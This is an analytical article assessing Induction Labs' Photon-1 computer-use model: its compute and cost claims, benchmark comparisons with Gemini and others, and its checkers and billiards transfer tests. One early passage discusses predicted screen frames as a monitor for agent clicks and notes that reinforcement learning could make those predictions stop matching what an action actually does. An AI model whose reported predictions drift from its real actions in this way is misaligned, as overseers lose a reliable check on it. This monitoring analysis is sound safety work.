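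Training a version from random parameters would take much less compute. Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison for robots, between their model and a version without the extra video training. Induction Labs made this kind of comparison for checkers and billiards but has not reported one for computer use, the task it built Photon-1 to do. The version without pretraining might fail so often that reinforcement learning couldn't start, but that result would also be informative.

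### Looking at what the model predicts

A person could in principle look at Photon-1's predicted frame before the click happens. The prediction consists of codes that describe changes from the previous frame, so a decoder would need both the codes and that frame, which is always available, to produce a picture. This is easier with some robot systems because their predictions are already video. *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (John, 2026) describes one such system from Yilun Du's team at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Before the robot moves, the system uses video to predict what will happen.

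A predicted frame could be a useful safeguard for a computer-use agent. If the user asked for a draft email and the predicted frame showed "Message sent", a supervisor or a monitoring program could stop the click. Language-model agents can describe their plans in words, but a predicted frame shows the expected result as a screen that anyone who uses the software can recognize.

However, the picture would cover only one step, and it wouldn't reveal differences that don't show on the screen, such as whether a closed document was saved. It would also show the model's prediction, which may differ from what the click does. Reinforcement learning could make the pictures even less reliable. If the reward trains the predicted tokens along with the actions, training will favor whatever predictions lead to successful actions, even if they no longer resemble the next screen. Keeping the next-frame loss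 during reinforcement learning would help prevent this.

### Learning by exploring instead of watching

In November 2026, Induction Labs was also working on a very different source of training data. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), a method called intrinsic discovery let a model gather its own experience in a terminal and reach up to five times more diverse states. A world model trained on the resulting data, with no human-supervised data in that stage, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark whose material the world model hadn't trained on.

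The benchmark appears to be AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2. The original AgentWorldBench comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes language models that simulate environments for agents. The paper's terminal model receives the terminal's current state and the user's keystrokes, and must predict exactly what the terminal will show next. If the newer version works the same way, Induction Labs' model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting what commands do, but not necessarily at choosing commands to complete a task.

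Exploration makes up for much of what screen recordings lack. The model issues every command itself, so the training data can include the action that came before each change. The model can also learn the consequences of mistakes that a competent presenter would never record, such as deleting a file that another program needs.

Diversity alone is a weak sign of useful experience, though. A command that prints random numbers produces a new screen every time and teaches the model almost nothing. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 ways of rewarding an agent for exploring without a task. Some encourage curiosity, for example by rewarding the agent when its world model predicts badly. Others reward visits to rarely seen states, or behavior with clearly distinguishable results. The team then used each agent's world model to train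 it for real tasks, and measured its performance before it had practiced any of them.

Curiosity worked best overall. Many methods matched an agent trained on the task itself when controlling simulated bodies that had to balance, walk or run. In Craftax, a game about gathering resources and crafting tools, the best method reached 51 percent of such an agent's performance. Many of the methods that reward rare states or distinguishable behavior beat random exploration with the simulated bodies but did no better than it in Craftax. Office software is probably more like Craftax, since a useful result often depends on doing several things in the right order.

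Exploration also can't show a model what people want. An agent could learn what every menu item in a spreadsheet program does without learning that accountants reconcile two columns at the end of the month. Recordings show that, so the two kinds of data could complement each other. A terminal is the easier place to start exploring, because restoring a saved copy of a virtual machine undoes any command. Exploring a desktop that is logged in to a Google account is riskier, because restoring a saved copy doesn't unsend an email.

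## The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite

Induction Labs tested the finished Photon-1 agent against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on its own set of computer tasks and reports that Photon-1 did better. It also says that Google's model took at least 30 times as much computation to pretrain and costs about three times as much to run.

### The private benchmark

The MarkTechPost article that gmagazine reposted gives no scores, task list, number of attempts or settings for Gemini. Photon-1 might have won by 40 percentage points or by one. A small lead could easily be luck. If two equally good agents each try 100 tasks once and complete about half of them, their scores will differ by 7 or more percentage points about a third of the time.

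Google's March 2026 launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, presents the model as a fast, cheap option for high-volume work. The model can operate a desktop, though it wasn't built around computer use. Google DeepMind's page about its successor, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, lists the older model's score as 54.3 percent on OSWorld-Verified, the public benchmark Lu and colleagues used for VideoAgentTrek.

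The test setup can affect a score as much as the choice of model. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the benchmark's official results, lists several models under more than one setup.

| Model | Setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | At most 15 steps | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most 50 steps | 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most 100 steps | 62.9% |
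| o3 (OpenAI) | On its own, at most 100 steps | 23.0% |
| o3 | Inside Agent S2.5, at most 100 steps | 56.0% |

Agent S2.5, a program that organizes a model's work on a computer, more than doubled o3's score. Induction Labs had to make similar setup choices for Gemini, including how much the model could reason before acting. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* lists four levels of "thinking", from minimal to high. Induction Labs may also have had to invent a format for Gemini's clicks, since Google had previously offered computer use only through a separate Gemini 2.5 model, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. An awkward format could have unintentionally lowered Gemini's score by many points.

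The comparison also depends on whether Photon-1 had practiced on similar tasks. Induction Labs already had Linux virtual machines and programs for checking results, and may well have built the benchmark from them. Even if every test task was new, Photon-1 might have practiced with the same applications, style of instructions and kind of result that passes the check, all of which would have been new to Gemini. Familiarity can make a large difference, as it did for one version of Yu and colleagues' robot model, which did less than half as well on new tasks as on familiar ones. Induction Labs could help most by adding a separate score for applications that appeared in neither the labeled trajectories nor the practice.

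### Counting the training compute

The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Induction Labs used this formula for Gemini, but its figure for Photon-1 matches an estimate based on chip time instead. An H200 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the usual 16-bit format, and the company reports using 40 percent of its chips' capacity.

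| Model | Calculation | FLOPs | Gemini's estimate divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6 × 8 billion × 25 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Photon-1, as reported | 30,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 | about 4.4 × 10²² | 27 |
| Photon-1, by Gemini's formula | 6 × 5 billion × 552 billion | 1.7 × 10²² | 72 |

The second calculation gives 4.3 × 10²², which is close enough given the rounding. But the match is weak evidence, because developers normally calculate utilization by dividing the model's operations by the number their chips could have done in the same time. The three figures would therefore agree even if the company had miscounted the operations.

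Most of the gap between Photon-1's two figures probably comes from attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones. The formula omits attention, which takes more computation per token as the context gets longer. If Photon-1 has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers, which would be typical for its size, attention over a full 32K-token context would take an average of 26 billion operations per token, nearly as many as the 30 billion in the formula. The total would then be 3.1 × 10²². Some developers count attention as if each token were also compared with later ones, which would give 4.5 × 10²², very close to the reported figure. The encoder may also account for part of the difference.

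Induction Labs' ratio of 27 counts attention for Photon-1 but not for Gemini, which makes the comparison less favorable to Photon-1. Adding attention to Gemini's figure would raise the ratio, though probably not as far as 72, since developers often do most of their pretraining on shorter contexts.

The much bigger uncertainty is that Gemini's 8 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens are Induction Labs' estimates. They are plausible, since *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, a newsletter issue from DeepLearning.AI, describes an open Nvidia model that uses 12 billion parameters per token and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. If Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched that model, the ratio would be 41. If both estimates were double the true figures, it would be 7.

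We can be much more confident that Photon-1 took less compute to train than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite than about how much less it took. For the two models to have used equal compute, Google would have had to train an 8-billion-parameter model on only about 0.9 trillion tokens, less than a twentieth of the number used to train Ling-flash-2.0.

### Distillation and other missing costs

Induction Labs justifies "at least 30" partly by arguing that Google probably distilled Flash-Lite. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, for instance by matching the probabilities the larger model gives to each possible next token. The small model learns more from each token this way, but running the larger model takes compute that the 6ND formula doesn't count.

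If the larger model used 100 billion parameters per token and processed all 25 trillion tokens, it would add 2 × 100 billion × 25 trillion, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is over four times the estimate for training Flash-Lite itself. Including it would raise the ratio to about 140. Attributing all the compute used to train the larger model to Flash-Lite as well would be unfair, because Google would have trained that model anyway to sell it and can use it to teach several smaller ones.

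Photon-1's figure is also incomplete. It covers pretraining, but not the filtering of 2 billion videos, the keyframe model, failed experiments or the later training. Reinforcement learning may have added little compute. A million attempts of forty actions each, at 1,920 tokens per action, would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs to generate and train on once, or 7 percent of the pretraining total. Its share of chip-hours would be higher, because chips work less efficiently when a model generates one token at a time. If a stronger model produced the labeled trajectories, Photon-1 also benefited from a larger model's training, and the company should count that help if it counts the same kind for Gemini.

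### Cost per token

The reported running costs are $0.11 per million tokens for Photon-1 and $0.36 for Gemini. Both are averages that assume ten input tokens for every output token, which Induction Labs says matches its computer-use tests:

Photon-1: (10 × $0.06 + 1 × $0.60) ÷ 11 = $0.11

Gemini: (10 × $0.25 + 1 × $1.50) ÷ 11 = $0.36

The $0.25 and $1.50 are the prices Google charges customers, while Photon-1's $0.06 and $0.60 are Induction Labs' breakeven costs on its own hardware. The threefold saving therefore comes from comparing Google's prices with Induction Labs' costs. If Induction Labs sold tokens at twice their cost, the saving would shrink to 1.7-fold. Google's costs aren't public, so outsiders can't compare the two companies' costs.

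Google charges a tenth of the normal input price for text and images it has already stored, which helps an agent because it sends much of the same history with every request. If nine-tenths of the input came from storage, Gemini's average would fall to $0.18, not counting a storage fee. Google also halves its prices for batch jobs, but that discount is less useful here because an agent can't take its next screenshot until it gets an answer.

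Photon-1 could also become cheaper. Its cost figure doesn't account for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This usually speeds up generation, so it could lower the cost of output, which makes up half of Photon-1's average cost.

Photon-1 probably writes out some or all of the predicted frame before acting. Each action requires at least one new frame of 960 input tokens, so if the 10:1 ratio describes Photon-1's own runs, the model must output at least 96 tokens per action, far more than a click needs.

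### Cost per task

A customer cares what it costs to get a task done:

cost per completed task = (calls per attempt × cost per call) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them, needs many calls or often fails. Suppose each call has 10,000 input tokens, and Photon-1 generates 1,000 output tokens, mostly to predict the next screen, while Gemini generates 100 with little thinking. An attempt with forty calls would cost 4.8 cents with Photon-1 and 10.6 cents with Gemini, which brings Photon-1's advantage closer to twofold. If Gemini gave two actions per call, it would need only twenty calls and cost 5.3 cents, nearly the same as Photon-1.

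Measurements on a public benchmark show how far the two kinds of cost can differ. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper from XLANG Lab, which developed the original OSWorld, reports what several agents spent on 108 long computer tasks. The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

| Agent | Cost per attempt | Tasks completed | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 |
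| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $22.30 | 8.3% | $269 |
| Kimi 2.6 (Moonshot AI) | $6.60 | 4.6% | $143 |
| MiniMax M3 (MiniMax) | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 |

Sonnet 4.6 cost a third less per attempt than Opus 4.7 but 45 percent more per completed task, because it failed more often. MiniMax M3, a better precedent for Photon-1, completed fewer than one task in twenty but still had the lowest cost per completed task. That saving only holds if checking which attempts worked is also inexpensive, and a failed attempt may have done harm, such as sending the wrong email.

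GPT-5.5 kept its costs down by doing 78 percent of its work through code, files and direct connections to programs instead of the mouse. It made about 150 tool calls per task, compared with nearly 600 for Opus 4.7, when both could make several calls at once. A script can rename 200 files in one step, but an agent that learned from videos of people clicking will probably click too, and its tokens would have to be very cheap to offset the extra steps.

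### A specialist against a general model

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite can also translate, transcribe speech, write code and answer questions about long documents. Google used compute to develop all of these abilities, but the benchmark tested only computer use. This makes Photon-1 look more efficient by comparison than it would if the benchmark also covered Gemini's other abilities.

General training helps with computer tasks. Text about spreadsheets, for example, teaches a model what a pivot table is for. A specialist that starts with such knowledge would therefore be a harder comparison for Photon-1 than Flash-Lite is. One candidate is Holo3-35B-A3B, a computer-use model from H Company. If its name follows the same convention as Photon-1's, it has a third as many parameters in total and uses 3 billion per token instead of 5 billion. In April 2026, four months before Induction Labs announced Photon-1,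 it scored 80.4 percent on the public OSWorld-Verified test, averaged over two runs. That is 26 points above Google's figure for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Beating Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite without any pretraining on text would be new. If the result holds up, it shows that a model trained on screen recordings, followed by labeled examples and practice, can at least match a cheap commercial model on some desktop tasks. That finding is interesting and doesn't depend on the exact compute ratio.

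The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite doesn't show that video is a more efficient starting point than text. To test that, Induction Labs could give an open model of similar size, pretrained on text and images, the same labeled trajectories and practice as Photon-1, then run both on the same tasks. The efficiency comparison would also have to count the open model's original pretraining. If the open model did much better on the tasks, a developer who can download it for free would have little reason to start from video, however cheap Photon-1's pretraining was.

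### Computer-use agents in late 2026

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was far from the best computer-use agent available when Photon-1 appeared. These OSWorld-Verified scores come from either Yutori's copy of the official results or Google DeepMind's table.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Official results |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 86.0% | Official results |
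| Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | Official results |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74.0% | Google DeepMind |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 72.1% | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 54.3% | Google DeepMind |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 50.7% | Google DeepMind |

Google's newer Flash-Lite scores 20 points higher than the one Photon-1 beat. It also costs more, at $0.50 per million tokens with the same 10:1 weighting.

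Photon-1 has no reported score on OSWorld-Verified. If the private tasks were equally hard, a score above 54 percent on them would put it at about the level that specialized models had reached by late 2025. That assumption is doubtful, but Induction Labs could easily run the benchmark itself. At 100 steps per task and 11,000 tokens per step, running Photon-1 on all 369 tasks would cost about $45 in tokens at its reported rate, plus virtual machine rental. The company already trains on Linux desktops, and OSWorld-Verified uses Ubuntu, a version of Linux. It may not have reported a score because it preferred tasks closer to what its customers want, or because it thought the score would look poor next to Holo3's.

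OSWorld-Verified is also becoming too easy to distinguish between the best agents, and XLANG Lab designed OSWorld 2.0 to be much harder. Its median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent must claim travel expenses on an old company portal. It has to follow a PDF guide, match receipts in an inbox to bank charges, find an employee number in an earlier report and adjust the claim when a new email arrives halfway through. It should also notice an inconsistency in the evidence and ask the user about it.

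In June 2026, the best agent completed 20.6 percent of these tasks, although it scored 54.8 percent when XLANG Lab gave partial credit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

Many of the benchmark's tasks take over an hour. XLANG Lab found that agents could mostly handle the buttons and the code. They failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026), which announces a model that generates working software interfaces frame by frame, cites the paper as evidence that the best language models struggle with "basic" tasks such as booking a hotel, but "basic" is a poor description of tasks this long.

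Scores have risen quickly since then. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 percent with partial credit by early September and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 72.6 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the larger sibling of the model that Photon-1 beat, had 30.6 percent. In November, Google DeepMind listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.2 percent on part of a later version, OSWorld-2.1, ahead of its own Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5 percent. (Those two scores cover only the tasks that work offline, and may count partial credit, so they don't compare directly with the earlier ones.)

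Photon-1's short context would probably make tasks this long difficult. When limited to one tool call at a time, Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task, about nine times the number of frames that fit in Photon-1's pretraining context. Photon-1 would have to keep notes in a text file or look at the receipts again.

Six of the benchmark's tasks might suit Photon-1 better because their screens keep changing between when the agent looks and when it acts. On a booking page with a moving pop-up, for example, an agent that pauses to reason may click where the pop-up used to be. Photon-1 has learned to predict the next frame and practiced in real time, so it should have an advantage on these tasks if it can act quickly enough.

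## Tests on checkers and billiards

The computer-use benchmark tested Photon-1 on the kind of work its training videos show. Induction Labs also ran two experiments to see whether pretraining on screen recordings helps a model learn about other things. It fine-tuned Photon-1 on checkers and simulated billiards, and compared it with two baseline models that had not learned from the recordings.

Photon-1 beat both baselines at both games, according to the article that gmagazine reposted. The article omits the checkers scores, the unit and time span of the billiards error, the form in which the language model received the frames, and whether all three models got the same amount of fine-tuning.

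### The two baselines

One baseline had Photon-1's architecture and size but no video pretraining. Induction Labs calls it the "vision encoder baseline", so it probably used Photon-1's trained encoder with a transformer that started from random parameters. If the fine-tuning was the same, any gap in performance between this model and Photon-1 is due to what the transformer learned from the recordings.

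That comparison is clean, but it favors Photon-1. If each billiards game lasts ten seconds, the 10,000 games contain about 480 million tokens. A common rule of thumb for training a transformer from scratch is 20 tokens per parameter, which is 100 billion tokens even counting only the 5 billion parameters that Photon-1 uses at a time. The baseline had about a two-hundredth of that. A much smaller network might have learned more from the same games, so a fair test of training from scratch would try several sizes.

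The other baseline was Ling-flash-2.0, a language model from Inclusion AI, part of the Chinese company Ant Group. It has about 100 billion parameters and uses about 6 billion per token, so it is close to Photon-1 in size. Pretraining it on 20 trillion tokens would have taken about 17 times Photon-1's reported total compute. llmbase's *inclusionai Models* lists it as a text-only model released in September 2025, with a score of 65.3 percent on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students.

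Greater size or more compute therefore can't explain Photon-1's better results. But the two models differ in architecture, training data and experience with images, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered.

It also depends heavily on how Ling-flash-2.0 received the frames. Induction Labs might have added Photon-1's 390,625 visual codes to the model's vocabulary. Giving each code its own vector of 4,096 numbers would add 1.6 billion randomly initialized parameters, and the model would have to learn what the codes mean from a small set of games. Building each code's vector from its eight rounded values would be much easier, because that takes only 40 new vectors (five for each value). Or the company might have written the game positions as text, which a language model can already process.

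### Checkers

For the checkers experiment, Induction Labs used 20,000 tournament games from the Open Checkers Archive 2.0. The archive stores games as text, in which "11-15" means a piece moved from square 11 to square 15, so the company presumably drew the boards to turn the games into video.

The tests measured the models' move quality and their world simulation, which means predicting how the board will change. Counting correct squares is a lenient measure of world simulation. An ordinary move changes only two of the 64 squares, so a model that always copied the previous board would get 97 percent of squares right without knowing any rules. Requiring the whole board to be right is stricter, especially if the model has to continue from its own predictions. A model that predicts each board correctly 99 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of getting through 50 moves without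 an error.

It also matters whether the model is given the player's move. The rules and the move together determine the next board exactly, but a model that isn't given the move has to predict it, and even a perfect simulator of the game would often be wrong.

Evaluators normally measure move quality by comparing the model's moves with those of a strong checkers program. But captures are compulsory in checkers, so players often have only one legal move. By a common estimate, a position offers 2.8 legal moves on average, so a program that picked legal moves at random would choose the best one more than a third of the time. The score should leave out positions with only one legal move. Another option is to count the moves that turn a draw into a loss, which is a meaningful standard because computer scientists proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. This count would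 separate models less clearly, though, because several moves often keep the draw.

Many tournaments also choose the first three moves by lot from a fixed list, so the same openings recur and a model could play them from memory. The most useful score would cover only positions that don't appear in the fine-tuning games.

Move quality is the more interesting of the two results. Predicting the next board mostly requires copying whatever hasn't changed, and Photon-1 had plenty of practice at that with menus and documents. Screen recordings are much less likely to have taught it good checkers strategy. It probably learned strategy from the tournament games, with pretraining helping it learn more from each one. That would matter because it trained on only 20,000 games, a five-hundredth of the number VideoWorld used to learn Go.

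### Billiards

For billiards, Induction Labs generated 10,000 games with a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move and collide, at five frames per second. It then compared each model's predictions with the engine's results using the mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |predicted value − true value|

The sum runs over all n predicted values, which are probably the positions of the balls.

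| Model | Pretraining | Mean absolute error | Change from no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon-1 | 552 billion tokens of screen recordings | 0.47 | 67% lower |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 20 trillion tokens | 1.15 | 20% lower |
| Photon-1's architecture | None | 1.44 | – |

The unit doesn't affect the percentages, but it matters for judging whether an average error of 0.47 is good. If the unit is the width of a ball, Photon-1's error would be equivalent to 2.7 cm on a real table, enough to miss many shots. If the unit is 1 percent of the length of a nine-foot table, the error would be 1.2 cm. The average may also include balls that weren't moving, which are easy to predict. If only two of 16 balls moved and the model placed the others perfectly, its average error on the moving balls would be eight times the overall average.

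The time span matters even more, because collisions magnify errors. Suppose a ball hits another almost head-on, but slightly to one side of where the model expected. The struck ball then leaves at a slightly different angle, and its sideways error grows to about:

new error = old error × distance rolled ÷ width of a ball

With balls 5.7 cm wide that roll 50 cm between collisions, each collision multiplies an error in position by about nine. An error of 1 mm becomes 9 mm after one collision and nearly 8 cm after two. After a few more, every model's predictions would be close to chance, so their scores would be similar. The threefold gap between Photon-1 and the network without pretraining suggests that the test used fairly short predictions or shots with few collisions.

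Short predictions are easy for much of a shot. Between collisions, a simple rule does well:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position

A simple rule would predict that a ball moves as far, and in the same direction, in the next fifth of a second as it did in the last one. Friction would typically make this prediction wrong by only a few millimeters. Induction Labs could easily run the rule as a third baseline. If it also scored around 0.47, Photon-1 might have learned little more than that balls keep moving in a straight line, but if it scored much worse, Photon-1 must have learned something about collisions or the cushions too.

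Other evidence suggests that billiards is hard for general-purpose models. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built BilliardPhys-Bench, which generates random billiards scenes with friction and elastic collisions and tests whether models can predict the motion from a single image. They found that current models that accept both text and images struggle with this kind of physical reasoning, so Ling-flash-2.0's poor result isn't surprising, and beating it is a fairly low bar. Photon-1 also had an easier task if it saw several frames, because a single image of a rolling ball doesn't show its speed.

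Ling-flash-2.0 still did better than the network with no pretraining. So even training on text seems to help with billiards, perhaps by giving a model a general ability to find patterns in a sequence and continue them. Some of Photon-1's improvement may have come from the same ability.

### Other explanations for Photon-1's lead

Induction Labs treats checkers and billiards as absent from the pretraining data, but a filter that selects screen recordings won't necessarily exclude games. People play checkers, chess and pool on computers, and many post recordings. If one recording in a thousand showed an online board game, the corpus would include about 2,000 of these recordings, with about 575,000 frames in total. The fine-tuning games would have about a million frames if they averaged 50 moves each, so even a rare kind of video could have given Photon-1 a substantial head start.

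This explanation is more likely for checkers than for billiards. One frame per second is enough to follow a board game, but a fast ball can cross a pool table between two frames. Photon-1 also had to adapt to billiards video with five times as many frames per second as its pretraining data. If it had seen pool games before, it would have learned what a table looks like and where balls tend to stop, but little about how they collide.

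Another possibility is that any large collection of video would have worked. Black Forest Labs and Runway, which develop models for robots, already rely on general video and didn't need screen recordings to get a model that could predict motion. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a robot model that was first pretrained on video, images and audio, with an emphasis on video. The company credits this broader data with making the model generalize better than it would from robot demonstrations alone. Runway reports that the results of testing robot control models inside its general video model have a correlation of 0.95 with real-world results.

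DYNA-2, a robot model pretrained on over a million hours of video of people cooking, tidying, folding and assembling things, provides more evidence that training on video can transfer. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that its score on 14 robot tasks, after some training on robots, rose from 20 to 53 percent as the amount of human video increased. It never turned a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90 percent of the time with a million. But DYNA-2 also learned from estimated hand positions and inferred actions, which Photon-1's pretraining did not include.

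If Induction Labs saved copies of Photon-1 during pretraining, it could plot a similar curve with little extra compute by fine-tuning each copy on billiards and measuring the error. If nearly all the improvement came in the first few percent of pretraining, Photon-1 probably benefited from something basic, such as learning to copy the unchanged parts of a frame. A steady improvement would suggest that it kept learning useful things from the recordings.

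The remaining explanation is that Ling-flash-2.0 couldn't read the frames properly. It may have learned a lot about checkers in pretraining, perhaps even from the text of the archive's games, but that would help little if it received the board as hundreds of unfamiliar codes. It may also have had to answer without first writing out any calculations, which would keep it from using much of its skill at mathematics.

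Each explanation needs a different experiment.

| Possible explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The recordings included similar games | Change the rules of checkers so that no existing video shows the game | Photon-1's lead shrinks |
| Any video would have helped | Pretrain the same network on an equal amount of ordinary video | The new model does about as well as Photon-1 |
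| Ling-flash-2.0 couldn't read the frames | Give it the positions as text and let it reason before answering | Its results improve a lot |

The ordinary-video model is the most important missing control. Without it, we can't tell whether Photon-1 learned anything from watching people use computers that it couldn't have learned from ordinary video. It would also take the most compute, since a full-size version would require another 30,000 chip-hours. Induction Labs could start by comparing two much smaller models.

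### Whether general ability comes from video or language

Ethan He, who led the development of xAI's video generator Grok Imagine and previously worked on Nvidia's Cosmos world model, thinks video models get most of their intelligence from language models. He made this argument after leaving xAI, in Latent Space's June 2026 interview *Why Video Agent models are next*.

His main evidence is the prompt rewriter, a language model that expands a user's request before the video model sees it. Developers train video generators on extremely detailed captions, so the generators take short requests literally. A generator asked for "a cat" might show a motionless cat on a white background, because the request didn't mention movement or scenery. The rewriter adds those details. With Cosmos, the rewriter was larger than the 7-billion-parameter video model, and it greatly improved a video of a happy sheep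 even though Nvidia hadn't trained the two models together.

This is good evidence that language models have driven recent improvements in generated video, but weaker evidence about where the video model's other abilities come from. A rewriter can specify a sheep running down a hill, but the video model still has to generate the sheep's movements. One of the interviewers called the view "extreme" and suggested that developers need some of both.

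Yilun Du, whose Harvard team builds robot models that predict video, takes nearly the opposite position. In *Large Video Planner* (2026), he argues that the text used to train large language models doesn't capture the detailed dynamics of the physical world, and that robot models should learn primarily from video.

The billiards result modestly supports Du's view. The video-trained model predicted motion much better than the text-trained one, despite far less pretraining. But the result hardly tests Ethan He's claim, because a billiards simulation involves no vague request to interpret. The checkers result is closer to a test of general intelligence, since a good move requires some planning. However, it is hard to weigh without knowing the scores or how the board was presented to Ling-flash-2.0.

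Photon-1's tendency to use a chatbot for help fits Ethan He's view better. He expects future video systems to be language models that call a video generator as a tool, whereas Photon-1 is a video-trained model that calls a language model.

He also sees promise in screen recordings. In the same Latent Space interview, he predicted that a language model with very strong video abilities might solve robotics without first training in the real world. Once such a model could use computers and predict their future states extremely well, a robot might become another tool it controls. Photon-1 tests part of that idea without the language model.

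Induction Labs could test the two views more directly by pretraining a model on the same 552 billion tokens of screen recordings, but starting from Ling-flash-2.0's parameters instead of random ones. If most of a model's general ability comes from language, this version should do much better than Photon-1 on computer tasks and perhaps at checkers. If it did no better at billiards, that would suggest Photon-1 had already learned from video whatever text could add about motion.
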